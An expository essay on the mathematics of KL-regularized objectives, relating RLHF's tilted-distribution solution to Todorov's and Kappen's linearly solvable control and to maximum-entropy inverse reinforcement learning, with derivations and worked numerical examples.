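# From KL-Regularized Control and Control-as-Inference to Language Model Alignment: What Was Inherited and What Was Dropped

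## The KL-penalized objective and its exact solution

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, most of it from the web. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Much of this further training, called post-training, maximizes a numerical score for the model's replies minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another.

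The KL-penalized problem has an exact one-line solution. Control theorists and reinforcement-learning researchers knew both the problem and the solution well before anyone used them to train a chatbot. They also made assumptions, for instance about what the reference represents and where the reward comes from, and only some of these carried over to language models.

### Policies, rewards and the reference model

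Reinforcement learning is the study of how to improve behaviour using a numerical score called the reward. It improves a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The action is to switch the heater on or off, the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the current temperature. Physics then determines how the room warms or cools, and the next decision starts from the new temperature.

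Language models fit this picture loosely. The situation is a prompt, and the action can be a single token, but the standard treatment makes it the whole reply. The reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and it receives a single reward. Nothing corresponds to the room because, as Lambert points out, the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on the reply. Each episode therefore ends after one action. The older fields mostly studied problems in which an action affects the next situation.

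The reference model is a second, fixed policy, usually a copy of the language model as it stood before the reward came into play. Write p for the policy in training, q for the reference model and y for a reply. The KL divergence is then

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible replies. It is the average, over replies drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much more probable p makes them than q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) generally differ, and a good deal turns on which of them an algorithm uses. It is also infinite if p gives any probability to a reply that q rules out entirely.

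### RLHF in three steps

The best-known use of the penalized objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the usual example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT followed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was built. The team hired about 40 contractors and used a three-step procedure, adapted from one that OpenAI researchers had earlier applied to summaries and to the style of short texts.

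1. The contractors wrote examples of good replies, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, for 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number.
3. The team trained the model from step 1 to produce replies that score highly under the reward model. This used 31,000 further prompts, with no human labels, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

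The contractors preferred the largest resulting model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. GPT-3 had undergone none of the procedure, so this figure reflects the procedure as a whole and does not isolate the KL penalty's contribution.

Step 2 needs a way to turn comparisons into numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assumes that every reply has a hidden reward r(y), and that a rater prefers one reply to another with a probability that depends only on the difference:

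P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Training the reward model amounts to logistic regression on differences in reward.

This model's predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the rewards of every reply to a prompt changes none of them, and the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. The model is also an assumption about raters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local approximation because real labels also reflect ambiguity, fatigue and disagreement about values. A single scale of reward cannot represent a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

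### The objective

Step 3 is where the penalty enters. For a given prompt, the aim is to choose p so as to maximize

J(p) = (average of r(y) under p) − β KL(p, q).

The coefficient β, often called the temperature, is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference model. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model to obtain more reward. Some papers, including *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), write β for the inverse of this quantity, so in their notation a large β means a weak penalty.

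*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), which introduced DPO, a way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model, gives two reasons for the KL penalty. First, the reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from those will find replies whose high scores are meaningless. Second, the penalty preserves variety, whereas maximizing reward alone would make the policy collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. Both reasons are empirical claims about how learned rewards behave, and the mathematics below doesn't depend on either.

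It also does not depend on human feedback. Since about 2024, developers have also trained models heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where a program supplies the reward. In *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, Fan (2026) writes the same objective for both kinds of training and notes that only the source of r differs.

### Deriving the solution

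Many textbook proofs find the maximum with calculus and a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter proof, which also establishes more, needs only algebra and the fact that a KL divergence is never negative.

Both terms of J are averages under p, so they combine into one:

J(p) = Σ p(y) [ r(y) − β log( p(y) / q(y) ) ].

The reward r(y) is the same thing as β log exp(r(y)/β). Moving it inside the logarithm gives

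J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / [ q(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

This is almost a KL divergence. The obstacle is that the expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all replies, so it is not a probability distribution. Let Z be its sum, and divide by it:

t(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  with  Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Now t is a proper distribution. Putting Z t(y) in place of the bracket and separating out Z leaves

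J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p, t).

The first term does not involve p. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when p equals t. So t is the unique best policy, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

The distribution t is the reference model with each reply reweighted by the exponential of its reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) calls it the tilted distribution, the most descriptive of its several names. Z is called the partition function, a term from physics.

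The last equation also implies that any policy p falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(p, t), as *How to post-train on a surrogate* spells out. Maximizing a penalized reward is therefore the same as approximating a known target distribution t, with the error measured by the reverse KL, which averages over the policy's own replies. The forward KL, KL(t, p), averages over the target instead.

The solution requires only mild conditions: β must be positive, Z must be finite (an upper limit on rewards guarantees this), and the policy must be able to represent any distribution over the replies that q allows. Real training satisfies the last condition only approximately, because a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt and cannot adjust each reply's probability separately.

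Computing t exactly is impractical because Z is a sum over all possible replies, and a reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible forms. For a given reply, we can compute the numerator of t but not the denominator, so practical methods approximate. PPO in its usual RLHF form samples replies from the current policy, subtracts β log(p(y)/q(y)) from the reward of each, and adjusts the parameters to make replies that score well more likely. Averaged over samples, the subtracted term is the KL penalty. Fan claims an equivalence only at the level of the target, since practical algorithms may not reach it.

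### Three replies

To see how the formula behaves, suppose a prompt has three possible replies, A, B and C, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model strongly favours A.

| | Reward | Reference | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 0.7 | 0.353 | 0.002 |
| Reply B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 | 0.035 |
| Reply C | 2 | 0.1 | 0.373 | 0.962 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.96 |
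| KL from reference (nats) | | 0 | 0.335 | 2.1 |
| Value of the objective | | 0.40 | 0.684 | 1.434 |

For β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, 0.2 × 2.718 = 0.544, and 0.1 × 7.389 = 0.739. They sum to Z = 1.983, and dividing each by Z gives the column in the table. The logarithm of Z is 0.684, which matches the average reward of 1.02 minus the divergence of 0.335.

At β = 1, the optimal policy still produces the worthless reply A more than a third of the time, even though reply C is the best available. A policy that always gave reply C would have a divergence of log 10, about 2.3 nats, and so an objective of 2 − 2.3 = −0.3, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.4. At β = 0.25, the penalty for the same divergence is a quarter as large, and always giving reply C comes within 0.01 of the optimum. As β falls towards zero, the solution moves all its probability towards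 the best reply, and as β grows, it returns towards the reference model.

The solution depends heavily on the reference model. At β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of C against A by 7.4, regardless of their starting value. If the odds start at one to seven, C becomes slightly more likely than A. If the reference model had given C a probability of one in a million, the same tilt would have left it at a few in a million, too rare to show up in practice when sampling replies. If the probability were exactly zero, no reward could raise it. Zhao observes that neural language models rarely assign an exact zero, but that the probability of a whole sequence can be astronomically small, which in practice has much the same effect. Coverage is the technical term for how much probability the reference model, or the data, gives to the replies a good policy would produce.

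### Equivalence and descent

This mathematics predates its use with language models. Distributions of the form q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z are the Gibbs or Boltzmann distributions of statistical physics, with reward in place of negative energy, and statisticians have long called this way of reweighting q exponential tilting. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through control theory in the 2000s and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning around 2010, and writes that the literature on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered these results independently".

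That remark deserves some weight because Dymetman co-wrote several of the early papers applying such distributions to text. But it is an unsupported aside in a mathematical note, and it fits some papers better than others. Rafailov and colleagues did not think they had discovered the solution. They introduce it with the words "following prior work" and cite, among others, a 2007 robotics paper on reward-weighted regression.

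Later attributions do not settle where the formula originated. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits it to a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine on control as inference, while *EXACT* (2026) credits the DPO paper of 2023. Both sources are convenient references for the result, but neither is its origin.

Two fields can solve the same problem (equivalence) without one having learned the solution from the other (descent). Because this solution takes only four lines of algebra to derive, people will keep finding it independently, so a shared formula is weak evidence of descent.

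Equivalence and borrowing require different evidence. Derivations establish equivalence and show what each field had to assume to reach the common formula. Evidence of borrowing has to come from documents that show who cited whom, who worked with whom, and which terms and code one field took from another. Even a citation proves only that the authors knew a work by the time they published.

Knowing where a dropped assumption came from does not establish whether dropping it matters. Theorems can show that a method fails when an assumption does not hold, though often in examples constructed to produce the failure. Controlled experiments that vary the penalty, the reference model or the data can show whether the failure occurs in language models, at least those of the size and kind tested.

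Published training recipes record what developers do, but they are incomplete. Lambert notes that the makers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training. The recipes also don't separate the reasons for a choice. A developer may drop the KL penalty because it doesn't help, or because keeping a second model around takes a lot of memory.

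## Linearly solvable control and the cost of leaving uncontrolled behaviour

If a language model's reply is treated as a single action, the episode ends after that action. A robot arm or a car has to act many times, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. Control theory is the study of such problems. Control theorists usually minimize costs, which are the negatives of the rewards that reinforcement-learning researchers maximize.

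The central quantity is the value function v(x), the lowest total cost that a controller can expect from state x onward. In the Bellman equation, v(x) is the minimum, over the available actions, of the immediate cost plus the average of v at the next state. The equation is usually very hard to solve because the minimum makes it nonlinear and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system.

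In the mid-2000s two researchers independently found a class of problems in which a short calculation removes the minimum and leaves a linear equation. Emanuel Todorov, then at the University of California San Diego, worked with discrete states, and Hilbert Kappen, a physicist at Radboud University, worked with noisy continuous motion. In both versions, the cost of control grows the further steering takes the system from its uncontrolled behaviour. Todorov defined this cost as a KL divergence, and Kappen's cost turns out to be one as well, although it looks different.

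### The linear equation

Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, a conference paper of 2006, starts from a system that wanders at random among a finite number of states. Write q(x′|x) for the probability that the system, left alone, moves from x to x′. These probabilities are the passive dynamics, and they occupy the place that the reference model has in language-model training. The controller may substitute any other probabilities p(x′|x), except that a move with zero probability under q stays impossible. Each step then costs

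c(x) + KL( p(·|x), q(·|x) ).

The term c(x) is the state cost, an arbitrary non-negative cost for being in state x. The KL term is the control cost, which is zero when the controller leaves the system alone. Todorov interprets the KL divergence as an expected payment. Before each move, the controller sets a price, log(p/q), for every possible next state. It then pays the price of the state that occurs, or receives that amount if the price is negative.

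The smallest example is a coin, from Todorov's (2014) lecture slides, *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*. The coin is fair when left alone, and heads costs 1. The best controller lowers the probability of heads to 27%, for a total expected cost of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for leaving the coin alone and 0.69 for forcing tails every time.

To solve the general problem, put the cost into the Bellman equation:

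v(x) = c(x) + min over p of Σ p(x′|x) [ log( p(x′|x) / q(x′|x) ) + v(x′) ].

Now define z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Since v(x′) is −log z(x′), the bracket is the logarithm of p(x′|x) divided by q(x′|x) z(x′). As in the one-step problem, dividing q(x′|x) z(x′) by its sum, N(x) = Σ q(x′|x) z(x′), produces a KL divergence, and the equation becomes

v(x) = c(x) − log N(x) + min over p of KL( p, q z / N ).

The minimum is zero, and the controller attains it with the transition rule

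p*(x′|x) = q(x′|x) z(x′) / N(x).

What remains is v(x) = c(x) − log N(x). Exponentiating both sides gives

z(x) = exp(−c(x)) Σ q(x′|x) z(x′).

The equation is linear because the unknown z appears on both sides only multiplied by known numbers and added up. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) calls z the desirability because it is high where the remaining cost is low. The optimal rule reweights the passive dynamics by the desirability of each possible next state. This again gives a tilted distribution, with a separate one for each current state.

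Let Q be the matrix of passive dynamics and G the diagonal matrix with entries exp(−c(x)). Then z = GQz, so z is an eigenvector of GQ with eigenvalue 1. The known desirability of the states where the process stops fixes the scale. The remaining values can be found by starting with a vector of ones and multiplying repeatedly by GQ until the vector stops changing. Todorov proves that this always converges. In his simulations on random problems, the number of iterations did not grow systematically with the number of states, and each iteration takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Dvijotham and Todorov describe a standard test in which a car has to get from one hill to another. The method reached a controller of the same quality 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, the two textbook methods.

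A controller that doesn't know the passive dynamics can still estimate z from observed moves. After each move, it shifts its estimate for the old state slightly towards exp(−c) times its estimate for the new one. Todorov compared this with Q-learning, then the standard method, which estimates a value for every state-action pair. The two did equally well on a small grid, but Todorov's method was clearly faster on a larger one. Both learned from random behaviour, and Todorov notes that better exploration would help either.

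### Combining solutions

Linearity has a consequence that ordinary control problems lack. Suppose two problems share their passive dynamics and state costs but differ in the final cost, f₁ or f₂, that applies when the process stops. Their desirabilities are z₁ and z₂. Then w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, for any positive weights, also satisfies the linear equation, and it exactly solves the problem with final cost

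f = −log( w₁ exp(−f₁) + w₂ exp(−f₂) ).

If one controller takes a robot to the door and another takes it to the window, a weighted sum of their desirabilities gives the optimal controller for reaching either, with no new problem to solve. In each state x, this controller mixes the two transition rules in proportion to w₁z₁(x) and w₂z₂(x), so it mostly follows the door controller when the door is close. Dvijotham and Todorov use this property to build controllers for complicated final costs from controllers for quadratic ones.

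The property holds only when the combined f is a soft minimum of the two final costs, not their sum, so the method can handle "reach the door or the window" but not a compromise between the two.

### Noise sets the price of control

The logarithm that turns v into z is older than Todorov's or Kappen's work. Kappen traces it to Schrödinger in the early days of quantum mechanics, and its first use in control to Fleming (1978), in *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control*. The probability that a randomly diffusing particle leaves a region through a given part of the boundary obeys a linear equation. The negative logarithm of that probability is the minimum cost of a control problem in which a controller pushes the particle out through that part, at a cost proportional to the square of the push.

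Dvijotham and Todorov instead credit a later paper by Fleming and Sanjoy Mitter, and write that such results then remained "a curious mathematical fact" for decades. They also report that the KL identity behind the discrete derivation, which Todorov introduced to control in 2006, turned out to have appeared earlier in work on Bayesian statistics.

Kappen published the continuous version in 2005, in a short letter, *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, and a longer paper, *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory* (the online copies carry a 2008 date). The simplest case has one dimension. The system drifts at speed b, the controller adds a push u, and random noise adds a variance of ν per unit of time. The running cost is V(x) + ½Ru², so R is the price of pushing. The best push is −v′/R, where v′ is the slope of the value function, and the Bellman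 equation becomes

−∂v/∂t = V + b v′ + ½ν v″ − (v′)² / (2R).

Only the last term is nonlinear. Substituting v = −β log z produces two terms in (z′/z)², ½νβ(z′/z)² from the noise term and −β²(z′/z)²/(2R) from the last term. They cancel if β = νR, and the equation for z is then linear.

In one dimension this only defines β. In several dimensions the same β must apply to all of them, so the control cost in each direction must be inversely proportional to the noise in that direction. In the limiting case, Kappen writes, "no control is allowed in noiseless directions". In his example, an object has a position and a velocity, and a motor changes only the velocity, so the noise must also act only on the velocity. Noise that displaced the object directly would break the linearity.

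Kappen's condition makes the quadratic control cost a KL cost, as a calculation in Todorov's slides shows. Over a short time h, noise gives the next position a Gaussian distribution with variance νh. A push u shifts the mean by hu and leaves the variance unchanged. The KL divergence between the pushed and unpushed distributions is half the squared shift divided by the variance, or hu²/(2ν). Multiplying by β = νR gives ½Ru²h, the usual quadratic cost over time h. Without noise, the distributions shrink to separate points and the divergence is infinite. Dvijotham and Todorov explain that the controller can bring about only what could also have happened by chance.

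In text generation, as in linearly solvable control, the penalty for changing behaviour is smaller where the uncontrolled behaviour is noisier. Forcing a token to which the reference model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats to the KL penalty, while forcing one with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9. Changing the output therefore incurs a larger penalty where the reference model is confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

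For machines, the link between noise and control cost is mostly a mathematical convenience, since a motor's energy use does not generally fall when the wind picks up. *Bound-Optimized Task Choice for Path Integral Control* (2026) still introduces the link as a "simplifying assumption".

Kappen's other contribution was a way to compute z without a grid of states. The desirability of a starting point is the average of exp(−cost/β) over trajectories of the uncontrolled system, so it can be estimated by simulating the system without steering it. This average over paths gives path integral control its name. The estimate can be inaccurate when low-cost trajectories are rare. In Kappen's test, a particle had to pass a barrier with two openings, and most unsteered trajectories hit the barrier. With 100,000 of them, the estimated cost was still off by as much as 6. With only 100 trajectories, guided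 towards the openings and reweighted to correct for the guidance, the largest error was about 0.1. This is an early form of the coverage problem, because samples of uncontrolled behaviour reveal little about successes that it almost never produces.

Noise also sets the temperature β when the control penalty R is fixed, so it changes which behaviour is best. Kappen illustrates this with a spider that can get home by crossing a narrow bridge or walking around a lake. The spider should take the bridge if it is sober, but walk around the lake if it is drunk and swaying at random.

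### What the framework assumes

The theory's most restrictive assumption is that the controller sets the probabilities of the next state directly. Few machines allow this. A driver, for example, chooses how hard to press the pedal, and the pedal's positions allow only a limited set of next states. For problems with ordinary actions, Todorov constructed a linearly solvable problem that approximates the original. On a grid with obstacles, the approximate and exact values agreed closely (R² = 0.986), but he had no general guarantee that the approximation would be accurate.

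The passive dynamics are supposed to be a known fact about the world. For the car between two hills, they follow from gravity and the shape of the ground. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* studies navigation by a robot that has to learn them. But the founding paper was already flexible about what counted as passive dynamics. To find shortest paths through a network, Todorov used a random walk, which describes nothing physical. He gave every step a constant cost ρ and showed that, as ρ grows, v/ρ approaches the true path length. To imitate ordinary problems, he solved for the passive dynamics that would reproduce the given costs. Treating q as a modelling choice therefore predates language models, though using a trained model as q was a larger step.

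The KL cost is supposed to measure effort, and ½Ru² can fairly be read that way, at least when the noise condition holds. Text generation has no equivalent, because an unlikely token takes no more work to produce than a likely one. The KL penalty in RLHF therefore needs a different justification, such as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate.

Finally, linearly solvable control assumes a given cost function. An engineer specifies the penalty for a collision or a late arrival, and the optimal controller is by definition the desired one. In RLHF, the reward is estimated from human comparisons, so a policy can be optimal for the estimate and still be bad.

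### Text as a linearly solvable problem

Text generation satisfies the assumption that machines have most trouble meeting, which is that the controller can set the probability of each next state directly. *Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on adapting language models to individual users, treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The next state is the old text with the token added, so each token leads to exactly one next state, and its probability is also the probability of that state. The assumption therefore holds without any imitation or limit.

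*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, a neuroscience paper, makes the same identification for general problems in which each action leads to its own next state. It rewrites Todorov's derivation with rewards, a "default policy" and a temperature, in nearly the same notation as alignment papers.

The identification holds only while the model is generating the text. If a user replies or a search engine returns a page, the state then includes text whose probabilities the model does not control, and the equation for z is generally no longer linear.

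To illustrate the recursion, suppose that every reply consists of two tokens, each either A or B. At each step, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2, regardless of the previous token. The reply BB has a reward of 2, every other reply has a reward of 0, and β = 1. With rewards in place of costs, the desirability of a finished reply is exp(reward/β), and the desirability of an unfinished reply is the average desirability of its continuations under the reference model.

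Working backwards, BB has a desirability of e² = 7.389, and the other three replies have 1. After a first B, the desirability is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7.389 = 2.278.

After a first A nothing can earn a reward, so it is 1. At the start it is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.278 = 1.256.

The transition rule then gives the best policy. The first token should be B with probability 0.2 × 2.278 / 1.256 = 0.363, up from 0.2. After a B, the second should be B with probability 0.2 × 7.389 / 2.278 = 0.649. After an A, the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2, because changing them would add a penalty and gain nothing.

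| Reply | Reward | Reference | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0.64 | 0.510 |
| AB | 0 | 0.16 | 0.127 |
| BA | 0 | 0.16 | 0.127 |
| BB | 2 | 0.04 | 0.235 |

The probability of BB rises from 0.04 to 0.363 × 0.649 = 0.235. Treating the whole reply as one action gives the same result, 0.04 × 7.389 / 1.256 = 0.235. The desirability at the start is the partition function Z, and β times its logarithm, 0.228, is the best achievable value of the objective. The token-by-token method also shows how the change is distributed across tokens. The first token has no reward of its own, but its odds of being B rise by a factor of 2.278, the ratio of the desirability after B to the desirability after A. The soft value is β times the logarithm of the desirability, and researchers now call the logarithmic form of this recursion the soft Bellman equations.

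### Why the recursion does not scale to text

With two possible tokens and two steps, the calculation involves three unfinished texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion two-token texts, and each further token multiplies that number by 50,000. Dvijotham and Todorov write that their method easily handles millions of states, which is ample for controlling a car but far too few for generating a paragraph.

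The size of these numbers is only part of the difficulty. The linear method saves computation when many paths lead to the same state. A car can reach the same position and speed by many routes, and the equation needs to compute the desirability there only once. Text has no such sharing if the state is everything written so far, because each text has exactly one history, so two texts that differ in their first token never lead to the same state. The states form a tree, and working backwards through it takes at least as many steps as there are complete replies. The equation is still linear, but solving it saves nothing over summing Z directly.

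Kappen's alternative of averaging over samples from the uncontrolled system does carry over to language models. One can estimate Z by drawing replies from the reference model and averaging exp(reward/β). This works well in the two-token example, because one reply in 25 is BB. It fails when the replies that contribute most to the average are much rarer, just as it failed for Kappen's unsteered particles.

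### The recursion in 2026

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* recovers the linear equation by assuming that the reference model's next state depends only on the current one, and that the reward is a sum of terms r(a, b), each depending on two adjacent states. It forms the matrix G with entries q(b|a) exp(r(a, b)/β), starts from a vector of ones at the end of the reply, and multiplies by G once for every step back. This is Todorov's recursion with the reward attached to transitions instead of states. Far from the end of a long reply, the best transition rule approaches a fixed rule built from the leading eigenvector of G, as in Todorov's version for processes that run forever.

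The paper uses this framework to compare the tilted distribution with best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the allowed divergence is δ nats per token and a reply has m tokens, then with n = exp(mδ) the KL divergence between the two methods, divided by m, goes to zero as replies get longer. Best-of-n needs no training, but n grows exponentially with reply length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token reply requires about 22,000 samples. The result is also limited by the assumption that the reward splits into local terms, which holds for a penalty on repeating a word but not for the correctness of a proof.

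*Diffusion Controller* (Yang, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) applies the older framework to image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears, and each step is a random move from one noisy image to the next. Earlier work on training such models with rewards called the next image the "action". Yang and colleagues point out that this action is the next state, so the problem already has Todorov's form, for which they cite his 2006 paper. The pretrained model's steps serve as the passive dynamics, and the reward arrives only with the finished image.

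Here too the exact solution can't be computed in practice, since the states are images and sampling from the optimal transition rule would require a computationally demanding estimate at every step. Yang and colleagues instead use the theory to design practical methods. For example, if the optimal process is the pretrained one plus a correction, a small extra network can learn the correction while the original model stays frozen. With Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older image generator, this architecture won more preference comparisons than other add-on methods and outperformed LoRA, a common technique that trains small additions inside the model itself. These experiments support the design but don't test the linear equation, which none of the training methods solves.

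Chow and colleagues use something close to the old idea of combining solutions, but with a different goal. They assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of several attributes, such as conciseness and factual accuracy. They train one policy for each attribute, then add up the policies' Q-values (the reward for a token plus the soft value of the resulting text) in the exponent of the tilted distribution. This is exact for a single step, where the Q-values are just the rewards, but not over several steps. The soft value is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so the soft value of a weighted sum of rewards generally differs from the weighted sum of the soft values. They prove a bound on the loss, but acknowledge that it does not shrink to zero even when the combined policies can represent the ideal one.

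Adding desirabilities, as Dvijotham and Todorov do, would be exact over any number of steps. But it would suit a user who accepts a reply that is either concise or accurate, and most users want both.

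## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and inferring rewards from behaviour

In linearly solvable control, an engineer writes down a cost and computes the behaviour that minimizes it. Writing down the cost is often the harder step. Taxi drivers, for example, trade time against fuel, stress and safety, but few could say how much weight they give each. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain demonstrated behaviour. RLHF also infers a reward from what people do, but its data are comparisons between replies. Both methods need an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

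### Choosing among the explanations

The usual method describes each path y by a list of features f(y), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of these features, θ·f(y), with unknown weights θ. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the weights. If the learner's paths have the same average features as the demonstrator's, they also have the same average reward, whatever θ is.

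Matching average features still does not identify a unique reward or a unique distribution over paths, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explain in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere makes every path optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Many different distributions over paths also have the same average features. Suppose three routes to the airport have zero, one and two toll roads, and a driver averages half a toll road per trip. The driver might split trips equally between the first two routes, or take the first route on three-quarters of trips and the third on the rest.

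Ziebart and colleagues settle the matter with the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), measures how spread out it is. Among all the distributions that match the data, the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, because any other would express preferences between paths that the data don't support. The selected distribution has the form

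t(y) = exp(θ·f(y)) / Z,

with θ chosen so that the average features match. To see why, take any other distribution p with the same average features, f̄. Its entropy is

H(p) = log Z − θ·f̄ − KL(p, t).

The first two terms are the same for every such p, so the entropy is highest when p equals t. For the airport driver, t gives the three routes probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116, and the inferred weight is −0.83 per toll road. The entropy of t is 0.90 nats, compared with 0.69 for the equal split and 0.56 for the other.

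This is the tilted distribution again, with a uniform reference and β = 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable, and a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Fitting θ is also maximum-likelihood estimation. The algorithm repeatedly raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's predictions, and lowers the weight of any that is less common.

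Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles. Their map had more than 300,000 road segments, with 22 features describing the roads and turns. On 7,403 withheld trips, with the start and destination given, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing inverse reinforcement learning method. These results support the model as a predictor of routes, but they can't confirm that the learned weights are what the drivers care about, since nobody knows the true weights.

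### Random outcomes

On a road map, each turn leads to a known street, but in many other problems the same action can have several outcomes. For these problems, the 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplies each path's weight, exp(θ·f(y)), by the probability of the random outcomes along that path.

The approximation favours risky options. Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge, for a reward of 0, or by a ferry, for a reward of 2 or −2 with equal probability. The bridge has a weight of e⁰ = 1, and the ferry has a weight of ½e² + ½e⁻² = 3.76. The model therefore predicts that the driver will take the ferry 79% of the time, although both options have an average reward of 0.

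Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to maximizing the entropy of whole paths, which includes randomness in the world as well as in the driver's choices. This favours actions with uncertain outcomes. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted entropy from the world "bonus entropy".

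Ziebart's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and a paper by Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this problem by maximizing causal entropy. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action, given only what the person has seen by the time of choosing, so the randomness of the outcomes no longer counts. The ferry's weight becomes the exponential of its average reward, which is 1, and the predicted split is even.

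In linearly solvable control, averaging the exponentials is correct because the controller can accept a penalty to make the good outcome more likely, which a ferry passenger cannot do. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, raise a similar objection to applying Kappen's theory in discrete time. The ideal distribution of next positions can be narrower than the noise, which the controller cannot reduce. The two approaches agree for text that a model writes without interruption, because the outcome of choosing a token is not random.

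### The soft Bellman equations

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning uses the same idea in the forward direction. The reward is known, and the aim is a policy that maximizes the total reward plus β times the causal entropy. Let V(s) be the best achievable value of this objective from state s onward, and let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The policy in state s should then maximize

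Σ p(a|s) [ Q(s, a) − β log p(a|s) ].

This has the same form as the one-step objective J(p) for language models, with Q in place of the reward and no reference model. The same algebra rewrites it as

β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β) − β KL(p, t),

where t(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β). The best policy is t, and the equations for the whole problem are

V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s′) over next states s′,

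p(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β ).

These are the soft Bellman equations, and V is the soft value. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derive them for β = 1. The first line has the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, or log-sum-exp, where the ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum over actions. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the maximum is 1, while log-sum-exp gives 1.31 at β = 1 and almost exactly 1 at β = 0.1.

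The difference matters because log-sum-exp also depends on the number of good actions. With n equally good actions, it exceeds the maximum by β log n. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. A model that values each first road only by its best continuation predicts an even split between the two first roads, so the separate route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. Under the soft equations with β = 1, the shared road's value is higher by log 2, so the driver takes it two times in three, and each route has a probability of one third.

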